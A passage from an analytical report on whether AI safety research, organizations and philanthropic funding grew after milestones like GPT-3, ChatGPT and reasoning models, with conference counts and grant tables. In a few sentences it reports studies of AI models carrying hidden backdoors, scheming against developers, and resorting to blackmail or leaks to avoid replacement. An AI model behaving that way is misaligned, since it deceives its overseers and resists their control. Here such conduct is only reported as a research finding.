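| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 26 | 31 | 48 |
| All papers accepted there | 3,669 | 4,674 | 4,998 |
| Preprints on how models work internally | 34 | 69 | 81 |
| Technical organizations founded | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Non-technical organizations founded | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grants for AI governance | $1.5 million | $3.6 million | $10.3 million |

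The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, before the submission deadlines for all the 2021 conferences, so researchers had time to respond. Yet the number of safety papers grew by 19%, while the number of all accepted papers grew by 27%. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* found moderate growth at the leading conferences before 2022, and safety did not keep up even with that.

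The conference count rules out a response that doubled safety research, but it could have missed one that added a quarter. If the safety share had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 33 safety papers in 2021, and they accepted 31. A doubling would have produced about 66. An increase of a quarter would have produced about 41, and with counts this small, chance alone could explain a gap of ten.

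Silva's data from ten conferences suggest somewhat more growth. Those conferences had 34 safety papers in 2020 and an average of 63 a year over the next two years, an increase of 85%. The same comparison at the three machine-learning conferences gives 52%. The difference may be because Silva's data include the main conferences on language processing, where GPT-3 mattered most.

Preprints on how models work internally doubled in 2021, possibly in response to GPT-3. But Olah and others had begun publishing a prominent series on the subject in March 2020, two months before the GPT-3 paper, and most of their early work concerned image-recognition networks.

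Governance grants almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2020, before donors had much time to react to GPT-3, but they started from only $0.4 million.

### Who started the organizations of 2021 and 2022

The 23 technical organizations of 2021 and 2022 include seven professors' research groups, four companies, a student team at Harvard and one independent researcher. The other ten are nonprofits and programs such as MATS. The headcount lists only five of the 23 under language model safety, but it categorizes organizations by their work in 2025 and puts most groups with a broad focus under a miscellaneous heading.

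GPT-3's influence on founders is easiest to judge for the best-known groups. EleutherAI, one of the three founded in 2020, has the most direct link to GPT-3, because volunteers started it that July to build an open copy of the model. Reproducing a powerful model is an odd kind of safety work, though, and many of the volunteers may have joined for the engineering.

Dario Amodei, a senior author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues in late 2020 or early 2021, and they founded Anthropic. He has since said in interviews that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group was convinced that models would keep improving as they grew and that making them safe would take more than size. This is good evidence that progress in language models affected Anthropic's founding, but it is a chief executive's recollection, and he had worked on AI safety since at least 2015. He had also seen the models'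 scores rise from inside OpenAI, so he learned nothing new from GPT-3's public release.

Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI around the same time to start the Alignment Research Center, had an even longer record in AI safety. He helped launch AI Impacts in 2014, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and funded a prize for alignment research in 2017. GPT-3 may have affected when he left OpenAI, but he had been working on AI safety for years before it. Redwood Research probably also predates GPT-3, though it grew mainly in 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million.

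For these groups, GPT-3 probably affected when and where people worked on safety more than whether they did. That would explain why the measures differ. When a safety researcher leaves one organization to start another, the number of organizations rises but the number of researchers stays the same. A new organization may also publish less while it hires.

Funding is a rival explanation for the wave. In the July 2026 project's data, Open Philanthropy's yearly giving to technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, compared with $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. With that money and the cryptocurrency donations of 2021 and 2022, founders could pay for projects they had wanted to start for years.

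The professors' groups and the companies relied less on donors, and some may have turned to safety because language models were starting to work. Without dated statements from them, GPT-3 remains a plausible cause of part of the wave.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind announced its protein-folding result on 30 November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper and two years before ChatGPT. Yearly counts can't separate its effect from GPT-3's, and a longer window would also include ChatGPT's.

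The most obvious safety concern about AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is that someone could use such tools to make a biological weapon. Only three of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count from 2019 to 2026 deal mainly with biological risk. Biosecurity specialists usually publish elsewhere, so the count may have missed their response. *Timeline of AI safety* also leaves AlphaFold out of its highlights for 2020 and 2021.

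### Why a response might be missing

Lack of access probably explains part of the weak reaction to GPT-3. Most researchers could not test the model freely until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and the number of safety papers then grew faster, by 55% in 2022. Similarly, people could watch AlphaGo play but not use it. GPT-2 is the counterexample, since anyone could download and experiment on the full model by the end of 2019. But GPT-2 could not reliably follow instructions, so researchers had little reason to test whether it would follow dangerous ones.

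Narrowness explains the lack of visible growth after Watson, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 better than it does after the language models. A machine that only plays Go does not look like a step toward one that could take over the world, even if its underlying method is general. Karnofsky paid more attention to the spread of deep learning across tasks than to any single result, and a funder who thinks that way will have no particular date to respond to. AlexNet also looked narrow in 2012, when most people saw it as a better way to label photographs.

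Image-recognition networks gave researchers something to study, because small changes to a picture can fool the networks. Juric and colleagues found strong growth in research on defending against such attacks, and attributed growth in this and several other areas mainly to near-term uses such as transportation, medicine and robotics. On a broad definition of AI safety, AlexNet did produce a response, but the narrow counts exclude most of it.

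A delay of more than two years is plausible for AlexNet, since the open letter came out 27 months after the contest. But allowing such a long delay for every milestone is risky, because some growth eventually follows each one. With a three-year window, the organizations founded in 2021 could be attributed to GPT-2, and AlphaGo's window would overlap with GPT-2's.

Little growth is visible after the early milestones, probably because almost nobody was counting. The spending estimates start in 2014, Riedel and Deibel's database is nearly complete only from 2016, and the conference count starts in 2019. Deep Blue came three years before the first AI safety organization, so there was nothing to count.

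The AlphaGo match drew an enormous audience, and spending estimates cover the years before and after it, but there is no sign of growth beyond what earlier commitments can explain.

### Missing responses and the choice of milestones

AlphaGo is the hardest case for the view that AI safety grew in response to visible advances, because it was the most widely noticed of the six milestones. People who hold that view can reply that a milestone matters only if the system seems general and people can use it. This is reasonable, but it is easy to choose conditions that fit ChatGPT after seeing its effect. GPT-2 partly met both conditions, and the evidence of a response to it is 17 conference papers.

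People who think AI safety grew ahead of advances in AI would predict flat counts after a milestone. In October 2017, after AlphaGo, Yudkowsky argued in a blog post that there is no fire alarm for general AI, meaning no event so clear that everyone feels free to react. But only three technical safety organizations were founded between 2017 and 2019, fewer than expected if insiders were building the field steadily. For this view to explain the surge in 2021, insiders' expectations must have changed, and Amodei's account is some evidence that they did.

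The lack of visible growth after these milestones is also consistent with the view that AI safety grew independently of advances in AI, but anyone who holds that view still has to attribute the 2021 surge in new organizations to growth in donations.

Anyone can support any of these views by choosing the right milestones. Growth followed both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but someone who picks Watson, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 can argue that milestones hardly matter. Histories of the field are selective too, since they tend to include the advances that people in AI safety remember discussing.

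Milestones are also so frequent that growth nearly always follows one. If the ten milestones from the start, plus AlphaFold 2, each get a two-year window, only about fourteen months of the fourteen years since AlexNet fall outside every window, three around New Year 2016 and eleven between March 2018 and February 2019. An organization founded on a random date in those years would have a better than 90% chance of appearing to respond to a milestone. A fair test would fix the list of milestones, the counts and the window length before looking at the results, and would report every milestone, including those with no response.

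## Did forecasts move funders before the public noticed?

Donors who follow AI closely may conclude from technical results that powerful AI will arrive sooner than expected, and fund more safety work before the public notices. The field can therefore grow without a famous milestone. The surge in technical safety organizations in 2021 and 2022 is the most likely example, because it started well before ChatGPT.

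People in the field call a forecast of when AI will reach some level a "timeline". The proposed chain runs from technical progress to a funder's timelines, from there to the grants, and from the grants to a larger field. Each step needs its own evidence:

- **Progress changed the timelines.** This takes two dated forecasts by the same person and a technical result that the forecaster gives as the reason for the change.
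- **The timelines changed the grants.** Giving should rise after the revision, and the rise should not have a simpler cause, such as a donor who became richer or hired more staff.
- **The grants enlarged the field.** The recipients must have hired people who would otherwise have done something else.
- **All this happened before the public saw a reason for it.** The grants must predate the milestone that later made the subject popular.

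The second step is the hardest to establish, because a funder can also commission a forecast to explain a decision it has already made.

### When a funder should spend

Several people have worked out how timelines should affect spending. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what work will help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

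Some work is nevertheless worth more if it happens early. Ord's examples were correcting the direction of the whole effort, acquiring skills, and bringing in people and money. He thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have to proceed in stages, though he was least sure how much this mattered. Ord used 2040, the middle estimate for human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts, and concluded that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth might be worth ten times as much.

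Ord recommended field-building because he thought AI was decades away. If a funder's timelines shorten, his argument favors moving money from recruitment to research, so forecasts that influence funders should change the kinds of grants they make as well as the amounts.

The following year Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made the case for preparing for early arrival even if it is unlikely. If AI comes late, many other people will have worked on safety by then. If it comes soon, only those already at work can help, so each of them counts for more. He compared the value of extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with the value of extra work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L):

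v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- p is the probability of facing each case.
- n is how relevant work done now will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness.
- r is the total work people will have done on each problem by the time they need the answer. It appears upside down because Cotton-Barratt assumed that each extra unit of work helps less as the total grows.

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late arrival. A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, at a steady exponential rate. Only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter in that model. Their medians, 0.22 and 3, multiply to 0.66, so work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

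A modest change in timelines would make the two models agree. The second model favors early arrival once it is more than a third as likely as late arrival. If AI is certain to come in one of the two periods, this requires raising the chance of arrival within 20 years from 18% to 25%. But the estimates varied so widely that Cotton-Barratt thought replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the conclusion.

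A small example shows how the best date to spend moves. Suppose a funder in 2020 has a sum that grows by 7% a year if invested. The funder can spend it once, on training people who then work on safety until powerful AI arrives. The benefit is the size of the sum multiplied by the years of work left. With the sum in 2020 counted as 1, the benefits are:

| Powerful AI arrives | Spend in 2020 | Spend in 2025 | Spend in 2035 |
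|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 30 | 35.1 | **41.4** |
| 2040 | 20 | **21.0** | 13.8 |
| 2030 | **10** | 7.0 | 0 |

The best date to spend is about fifteen years before arrival. At that point, waiting another year earns 7% but loses one fifteenth of the remaining working time, and the two roughly cancel. If the funder's forecast moves from 2050 to 2040, the best date moves from 2035 to 2025. If the forecast moves to 2030, the best date is 2015, which has already passed, so the funder should spend everything at once.

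Real funders don't know when AI will arrive, and their returns diminish as they give more, so they should spread out their spending. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models both conditions. Each year, a single funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer search then looks for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of a good outcome, given the funder's beliefs about when AI will arrive.

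With a safety problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule up to 2030 was to spend about 30% of the money a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. With a hard problem, the rate was about 35% for 2030 and below 10% for the later dates. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. In the medium case, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best rate only slightly, but moving it from 2050 to 2030 triples it.

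The model's inputs, around 40 adjustable parameters, were guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The two wrote that the model's biggest weakness was probably that it hardly covers safety research by outsiders. That omission turned out to be large, since outsiders account for most of the growth in safety papers at the three main conferences. The model also leaves out the possibility that a funder's grants make AI advance sooner, as the grant to OpenAI may have done.

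Cook and Corlouer published their paper on 24 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT was released. They assumed that donors close to effective altruism had about $32 billion, at least $4 billion of it for AI. More than half of the $32 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt eighteen days after the paper was published.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson (2017), who had debated the question with Yudkowsky years earlier, accepted in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that timing matters and concluded that large efforts were premature. He thought the only justification for them would be "foom", a scenario in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours or months. Otherwise, he argued, law, competition and politics should keep AI systems under control, as they do companies and governments,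 and people could deal with problems once they understood the systems.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. He concluded that "building up a field way in advance is crazy" and that people should build one only just before it is needed. He also worried that early alarms would teach the public to ignore later ones.

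Hanson's argument depends on how suddenly progress comes. If human-level AI could appear in one leap, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it appearing in any given year is half a percent, which he agreed would be high enough to justify acting. But he expected many small advances, as in most technologies, which would give plenty of warning. He thought AlphaGo was an impressive step, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

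*Some Disjunctive Reasons for Urgency on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson, suggested that the warning signs might already have passed. It noted that Paul Christiano thought foom unlikely but still considered alignment work urgent. In June 2022, Hanson complained in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that nobody in the debate had engaged with him for years.

Later events partly support both sides. Most of the growth in safety papers came after researchers had chatbots to study, which fits Hanson's belief that useful work has to wait for concrete systems. But the specialists the British government recruited in 2023 had needed years of preparation, and a funder who followed Hanson's dates in 2019 would have paid for none of it. Someone who expects AI in 2035 or 2040 and follows his rule of building the field just before it is needed would act much as in the example above.

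### How Open Philanthropy came to AI risk

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the main test of whether forecasts moved funders, because it was the largest private donor to AI safety for most of the field's history and explained its decisions in public. It was still a project of GiveWell when GiveWell published its report on risks from advanced AI in August 2015. The staff had discussed the subject informally for several years and already knew the main arguments. They thought it was worth investigating because the stakes were high and few philanthropists paid attention to it.

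They asked why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with these arguments. They paused the inquiry when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, attended it, and resumed once they had the open letter. They also looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and found what they read largely unconvincing.

Progress in AI plays a small part in this account. GiveWell cited many researchers' view that machine learning had advanced substantially, and surveys in which many gave a substantial chance of human-level machines within 10 to 40 years. It learned about recent progress mainly by talking to AI researchers, so it heard opinions that newspaper readers did not. But it called the date "highly uncertain" and argued that this uncertainty, combined with very high stakes, was a reason to prepare. The report cites no earlier forecast that had since changed.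 The events that mattered most were a conference and a letter, and by then *Superintelligence* was a best-seller and Elon Musk had already given $10 million, so GiveWell was not ahead of public attention in 2015.

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 posts come closer to the proposed chain. In May, he defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and discussed when to expect it, reviewing expert surveys, recent progress and past false alarms. He took the cause more seriously partly because he saw a real chance of such AI within twenty years, and partly because some technical problems were ready to work on. The second reason could have led a funder to give more even if its forecast had not changed.

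Open Philanthropy committed to AI before it spent most of the money. In a companion post on the foundation's site, Karnofsky described a larger "bet" on AI than on its other causes that year, though not necessarily a larger budget, because he was unsure of finding very large opportunities. The aim was to get up to speed and prepare for later grants. In September, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that the foundation deliberately gave major weight to individual leaders' views when choosing causes and grants. One leader's change of mind could therefore redirect millions of dollars, so it is at least plausible that timelines influenced grants.

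### The annual totals

The July 2026 project's data give yearly totals for Open Philanthropy's grants to technical AI safety. Single large grants explain much of each.

| Year | Total | Large grants that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | The contribution to the Future of Life Institute's grant round |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
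| 2017 | $43.2 million | $30 million to OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | $11 million to the Berkeley center over five years, $9.4 million to Redwood Research |

The 2015 total is a single grant, and the Berkeley center received 85% of the 2016 money. Most of the sharp rise in 2017 came from one decision to fund OpenAI. Without that money, the 2017 total is $13.2 million, about twice the 2016 figure.

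Other counts mostly support these totals. Cook and Corlouer gave two figures for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI up to October 2022, $157 million and $243.5 million. The lower figure is too small. The four years in the table already add up to about $133 million, and the $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute that the technical totals leave out, brings the sum to $188 million. A separate analysis of the foundation's grants database found $336 million since the foundation began, about a tenth more than the $304 million in the project's yearly totals, though the two may not cover exactly the same years.

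The 2021 peak depends on what counts as AI safety. Including the policy institute's grant could raise the 2019 total to match 2021's. Spreading the Berkeley grant evenly over its five years would also lower the 2021 total to about $73 million.

The analysis of the grants database gives about $46 million for 2023 and an estimated $64 million for 2024. These figures use a different definition from the $81.7 million, so they can't be compared with it. But the project's own data also show much less money for technical safety in 2023, at $24.6 million, so the drop after 2021 is probably real.

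### Forecasts set against grants

If forecasts influenced funders, giving should rise after forecasts shift to earlier dates. The next table lists four forecasts alongside Open Philanthropy's giving in the calendar year after each one.

| Forecast | Middle estimate | Giving the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 174 experts, as Ord reported in 2014 | 2040 | $1.19 million |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | about 2066 | $43.2 million |
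| Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 2050 | $81.7 million |
| Cotra's update, 2022 | 2040 | about $46 million (different count) |

The smallest sum followed a survey with one of the two earliest forecast dates, and the large increase of 2017 followed the survey with the latest. The surveys had different respondents and did not all ask about the same thing, so their dates are only roughly comparable. Still, nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy followed the surveys, and if any forecasts influenced it, they were its own.

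The best known of these is a 2020 report by Cotra, a researcher there, which estimated when training a transformative system would become affordable by comparing the computing power required with that of the human brain. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), she had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 by September 2022.

Her 2020 report came before grants peaked in 2021, but it probably just gave a more careful basis to a view that the foundation's leaders already held. Its median of 2050 was not obviously earlier than what they already believed. Karnofsky had seen a real chance of transformative AI by 2036 when he made the cause a priority, which is consistent with a median of 2050. By 2020 the foundation had been making large grants in the area for three years. The report may have made it easier to defend a bigger budget.

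The 2022 update shortened timelines by ten years, yet giving afterward was lower than at the peak. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that forecasts moved funders. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best annual spending rate only from about 10% to 12%, a change that ordinary fluctuations in large grants could hide. With the $4 billion they assumed, donors following the model would have spent around $400 million in the first year even with the later date, several times what they were giving. Something other than timelines was holding grants down, perhaps a shortage of good projects or of staff to assess them.

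The earliest case is also the clearest one of a forecast preceding a grant. Karnofsky published his reasons, including the twenty-year estimate, in May 2016, and the OpenAI grant followed in March 2017. But the foundation had made its first AI grant in August 2015, before he published any forecast. It had also been talking with researchers who wanted this work funded, and one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, was at OpenAI by the time of the grant. A desire for influence over OpenAI may explain the grant at least as well as the forecast does.

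Funders also paid for some of the forecasting. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, and in April 2023 it gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in machine learning partly to help forecast advanced AI. The FTX Future Fund paid $250,000 toward a survey on when AI would exceed human performance. Funders who worry about AI have reason to want such forecasts, so one would expect a steady stream of them whether or not they changed any decision.

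### What a peak before ChatGPT implies

The largest private donor's technical grants reached $81.7 million in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the first large rise in philanthropic money can't be a response to it. Those grants were far lower in 2023, although they should have risen after ChatGPT if visible advances drove growth. A much larger rise came in 2025. By the time the public became interested, the early grants had also helped create organizations, including the Berkeley center, and let Redwood Research grow. The link from grants to a larger field before the public noticed is the best-documented part of the chain.

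People who think growth follows milestones can still cite GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Cotra's report appeared the same year, so the dates can't show whether donors responded to the model, the forecast, or a rise in the value of their investments. Supporters of the milestone view can also point out that governments began to spend heavily in 2023, which no one attributes to private forecasts. An early rise in private grants is compatible with a later surge in both private and public money.

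Shorter timelines may matter less to careful funders than these arguments imply. Ord argued in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for the full range of dates. A funder who takes this advice already has grants suited to both early and late arrival. If the median date moved by ten years, the funder would change the balance between them, but wouldn't start or stop the program.

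### Grants and forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, forecasts and grants have moved in the direction the theory predicts. Cook and Corlouer noted that the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040 in early October 2022. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system. Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety totaled about $400 million in 2025, and one estimate for 2026 is $1 billion. The 2025 figure covers two of its funds, one of which may also support work on other global risks, so the rise from 2024 is smaller than it looks.

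The amounts also fit Cook and Corlouer's model surprisingly well. On a fund of $4 billion, their best spending rates for a problem of medium difficulty are about $400 million in the first year if AI is due in 2050 and $1.2 billion if it is due in 2030. The match is partly luck, because the fund they had in mind included Bankman-Fried's money and the actual donors' fortunes have changed since. Forbes put the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, at $8.2 billion in October 2022, and a later estimate was over $12 billion, so he could give more even with no change in when AI was expected.

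Staff may matter as much as money. The 2025 total consists of 226 grants, more than the roughly 200 in the foundation's first $336 million of AI safety giving. The average grant hardly changed, from about $1.7 million to $1.8 million. About 70 people now work on the foundation's AI safety grants, and it had to decide to hire them before they could approve any.

By 2025 the public had seen ChatGPT, reasoning models and the first agents, so this increase did not come before public attention. The same advances shortened forecasts and increased press coverage, and yearly totals can't separate the influence of one from the other. The foundation's internal budget papers might, if they show when its leaders decided to raise the AI budget. If they raised it in early 2023 and then spent two years hiring, they were probably responding to ChatGPT or GPT-4. If they raised it after a revised forecast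 in 2024, that would be at least one well-dated example of a forecast leading to more funding, though too late to explain how the field began to grow.

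## Growth from 2024 to 2026, against reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek R1 and the first widely used agents followed in 2025, and AI safety grew quickly in the same years. Some of that growth may be a response to these systems, but responses to a milestone can take years, so some could be a delayed response to ChatGPT.

### Measured capability beside the counts

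The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score was 125.8 with GPT-4, 142.3 with o1, 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the speed-up began some months before o1. Since then it has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

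METR's time horizon, a more informative measure of agents, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR changed its modelling, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about four months, though at an 80% success rate. By then METR's tasks had become too easy, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, the level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached.

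The table sets these measures beside counts of the field. The last row comes from the July 2026 project's table of events.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March) | 142.3 (o1, December) | 150 (GPT-5, August) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| METR time horizon | – | – | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
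| Safety share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) |
| Safety preprints on arXiv | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | – |
| Safety organizations founded | – | 24 | 7 | 0 (to June) |

Almost any two things that grew over these years will look connected in the table, so changes in the growth rate are more useful. The safety share nearly tripled in 2024, then rose by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Preprints grew by 146% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. In percentage terms, research on AI safety grew fastest just before reasoning models could have had much effect. In absolute terms, the yearly total of preprints rose by about 1,300 in 2024 and about 1,600 in 2025, which fits better with the new systems having had an effect.

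### Growth that came too early for o1

The release of o1 can't have caused the largest jump, because authors had to finish all 370 safety papers of 2024 about four months or more before it. NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences to close submissions, usually does so in May. The papers could have been responses to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or LLaMA.

Most of the 2025 papers were also submitted too early to be a response to reasoning models. If ICLR kept its late-September deadline, researchers submitting there had about two weeks with o1. Those submitting to ICML in January had about four months with o1 and only days with DeepSeek R1. Researchers submitting to NeurIPS in May 2025 were the first who could have started a project because of o1 and finished it without rushing. A response to reasoning models should therefore be clearest in 2026. The safety share rose by 2.3 percentage points that year,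 after rising by 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, so growth did not speed up enough to count as a second surge.

Founding dates support the same conclusion. If it takes one to two years to go from deciding to start an organization to founding it, the founders of the 24 organizations started in 2024 decided in 2022 or 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in those years, before o1.

The count of 7 foundings in 2025, a drop from the year before, is probably too low. The compiler took most new organizations from an analysis published in September 2025, and a group of three people can work for a year before an outsider lists it. The count of zero for the first half of 2026 is even less likely to be right. Any wave of organizations that o1, R1 or agents inspired would have started in 2025 and 2026, the years with the worst data.

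Timing alone still can't rule out that the new systems contributed to the growth of 2025 and 2026. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT would have been publishing by 2026, alongside people who had joined the field more recently because of agents. Their papers would count equally in the totals.

### A test by topic

The two groups might still write about different things. Researchers could not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing, or how to supervise agents until agents existed. General work on alignment or on attacking chatbots could have been a response to either ChatGPT or the newer systems. If reasoning models and agents drove the recent growth, the topics that depend on them should account for much of it.

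The three-conference count divides its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, which fall roughly into three groups. "Model organisms" are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior.

| Could the topic have followed ChatGPT? | Topics, with papers from 2019 to 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly, since it needs newer systems | Monitoring (53), multi-agent safety (45), scheming and deception (34), control (9), model organisms (5) | 146 (6%) |
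| Yes, or the newer systems | Interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199), scalable oversight (164), dangerous-capability tests (55) | 2,116 (91%) |
| Little connection to either | Agent foundations (27), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8), biological risk (3), AI welfare (2) | 66 (3%) |

Even if all 146 papers on the newer topics came out in 2025 and 2026, they would be only 8% of the 1,743 safety papers from those years. Had the yearly number stayed at its 2024 level of 370, there would have been 1,003 fewer papers, so the newer topics could account for at most about 15% of the growth. The rest is in subjects researchers were already working on.

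The grouping is also generous because some of the newer topics predate o1. Redwood Research had a research agenda on AI control by 2023. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic researchers trained models with hidden bad behavior and found that safety training failed to remove it. Some of the 146 papers could have appeared without any reasoning model.

The main objection to the test is that a topic label doesn't identify which system a paper studied. A 2026 paper on red-teaming a coding agent is counted under red-teaming, as is a 2023 paper on attacking a chatbot. An interpretability paper on R1 gets the same label as one on GPT-2. The share of papers that depend on the new systems could therefore be much higher than 8%. The team has published its labels and the classifier's reasoning for every paper, so a search of the 2025 and 2026 abstracts for reasoning models and agents would give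 a better figure. That search would probably overcount, though, because the phrase "AI agent" has become so popular.

Preprint counts by topic show a more mixed pattern. Papers on human feedback and related training methods went from 275 in 2023 to 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. Their growth was fastest in the year after ChatGPT and has slowed since, as one would expect if they were a response to it, although companies now use these methods so routinely that many of the papers have little to do with safety. Papers on how models work internally went from 125 to 257 to 657 over the same years, growing faster in 2025. R1 may have helped, since anyone could download it, but safety researchers' own advances may also have attracted people by giving newcomers better methods. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on finding recognizable concepts inside a large model, in May 2024, and Google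 DeepMind released a free set of tools called Gemma Scope that July.

The response to the new systems is easier to see outside the conferences. Apollo Research published *In-Context Scheming* in December 2024, three months after o1. It found that five of six leading models schemed against their developers in at least some tests. Redwood's *Ctrl-Z*, on controlling agents, followed in April 2025. In June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models in contrived situations. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked information to avoid replacement. A month later, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should preserve their ability to read models' written reasoning, a proposal that would have made little sense before o1.

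All these organizations existed before o1, and they responded to it within three to ten months by assigning their own staff to new research topics. This supports the steady-growth view for the field's own organizations, but not for the conference papers, most of which come from elsewhere.

### Donors and companies

Private donors' spending on AI safety is growing much faster than researchers' output. The following figures come from a mid-2026 digest of funders, and many are the compiler's estimates.

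| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five smaller funders | $19 million | at least $30 million |
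| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

The total would more than triple in a year, but the 2026 figures are uncertain. For Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, the compiler doubled the amount added to its running total by June. For the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the compiler started from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. The funders also give to one another's projects, so the total can count the same dollar twice.

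The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so when the company's products succeed, the foundation can afford to give more to safety whether or not anyone there is more worried. Some of the growth expected in 2026 may therefore come from AI advances raising share prices, rather than from advances alarming people into giving, as in the usual story about milestones. The timing of that growth will depend on when owners can sell their shares.

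Organizations take time to turn grants into staff. The research group FAR.AI, founded in 2022, received commitments of over $30 million during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the following year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also planned to train at least 20 fellows a year. A count of funding would place the whole sum in 2025, while most of the increase in headcount would come in 2026 and later. The funders include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, so some of the money may have been granted twice, first to the center and then to FAR.AI.

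Companies have given less to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund that awarded $4 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in 2025. Investors have put far more into companies that sell safety or security products. Goodfire, which works on interpretability, raised $50 million in one round, while the July 2026 project found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. The spread of reasoning models and agents among business customers gave investors reason to expect demand for such products, but so did chatbots.

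### State institutes

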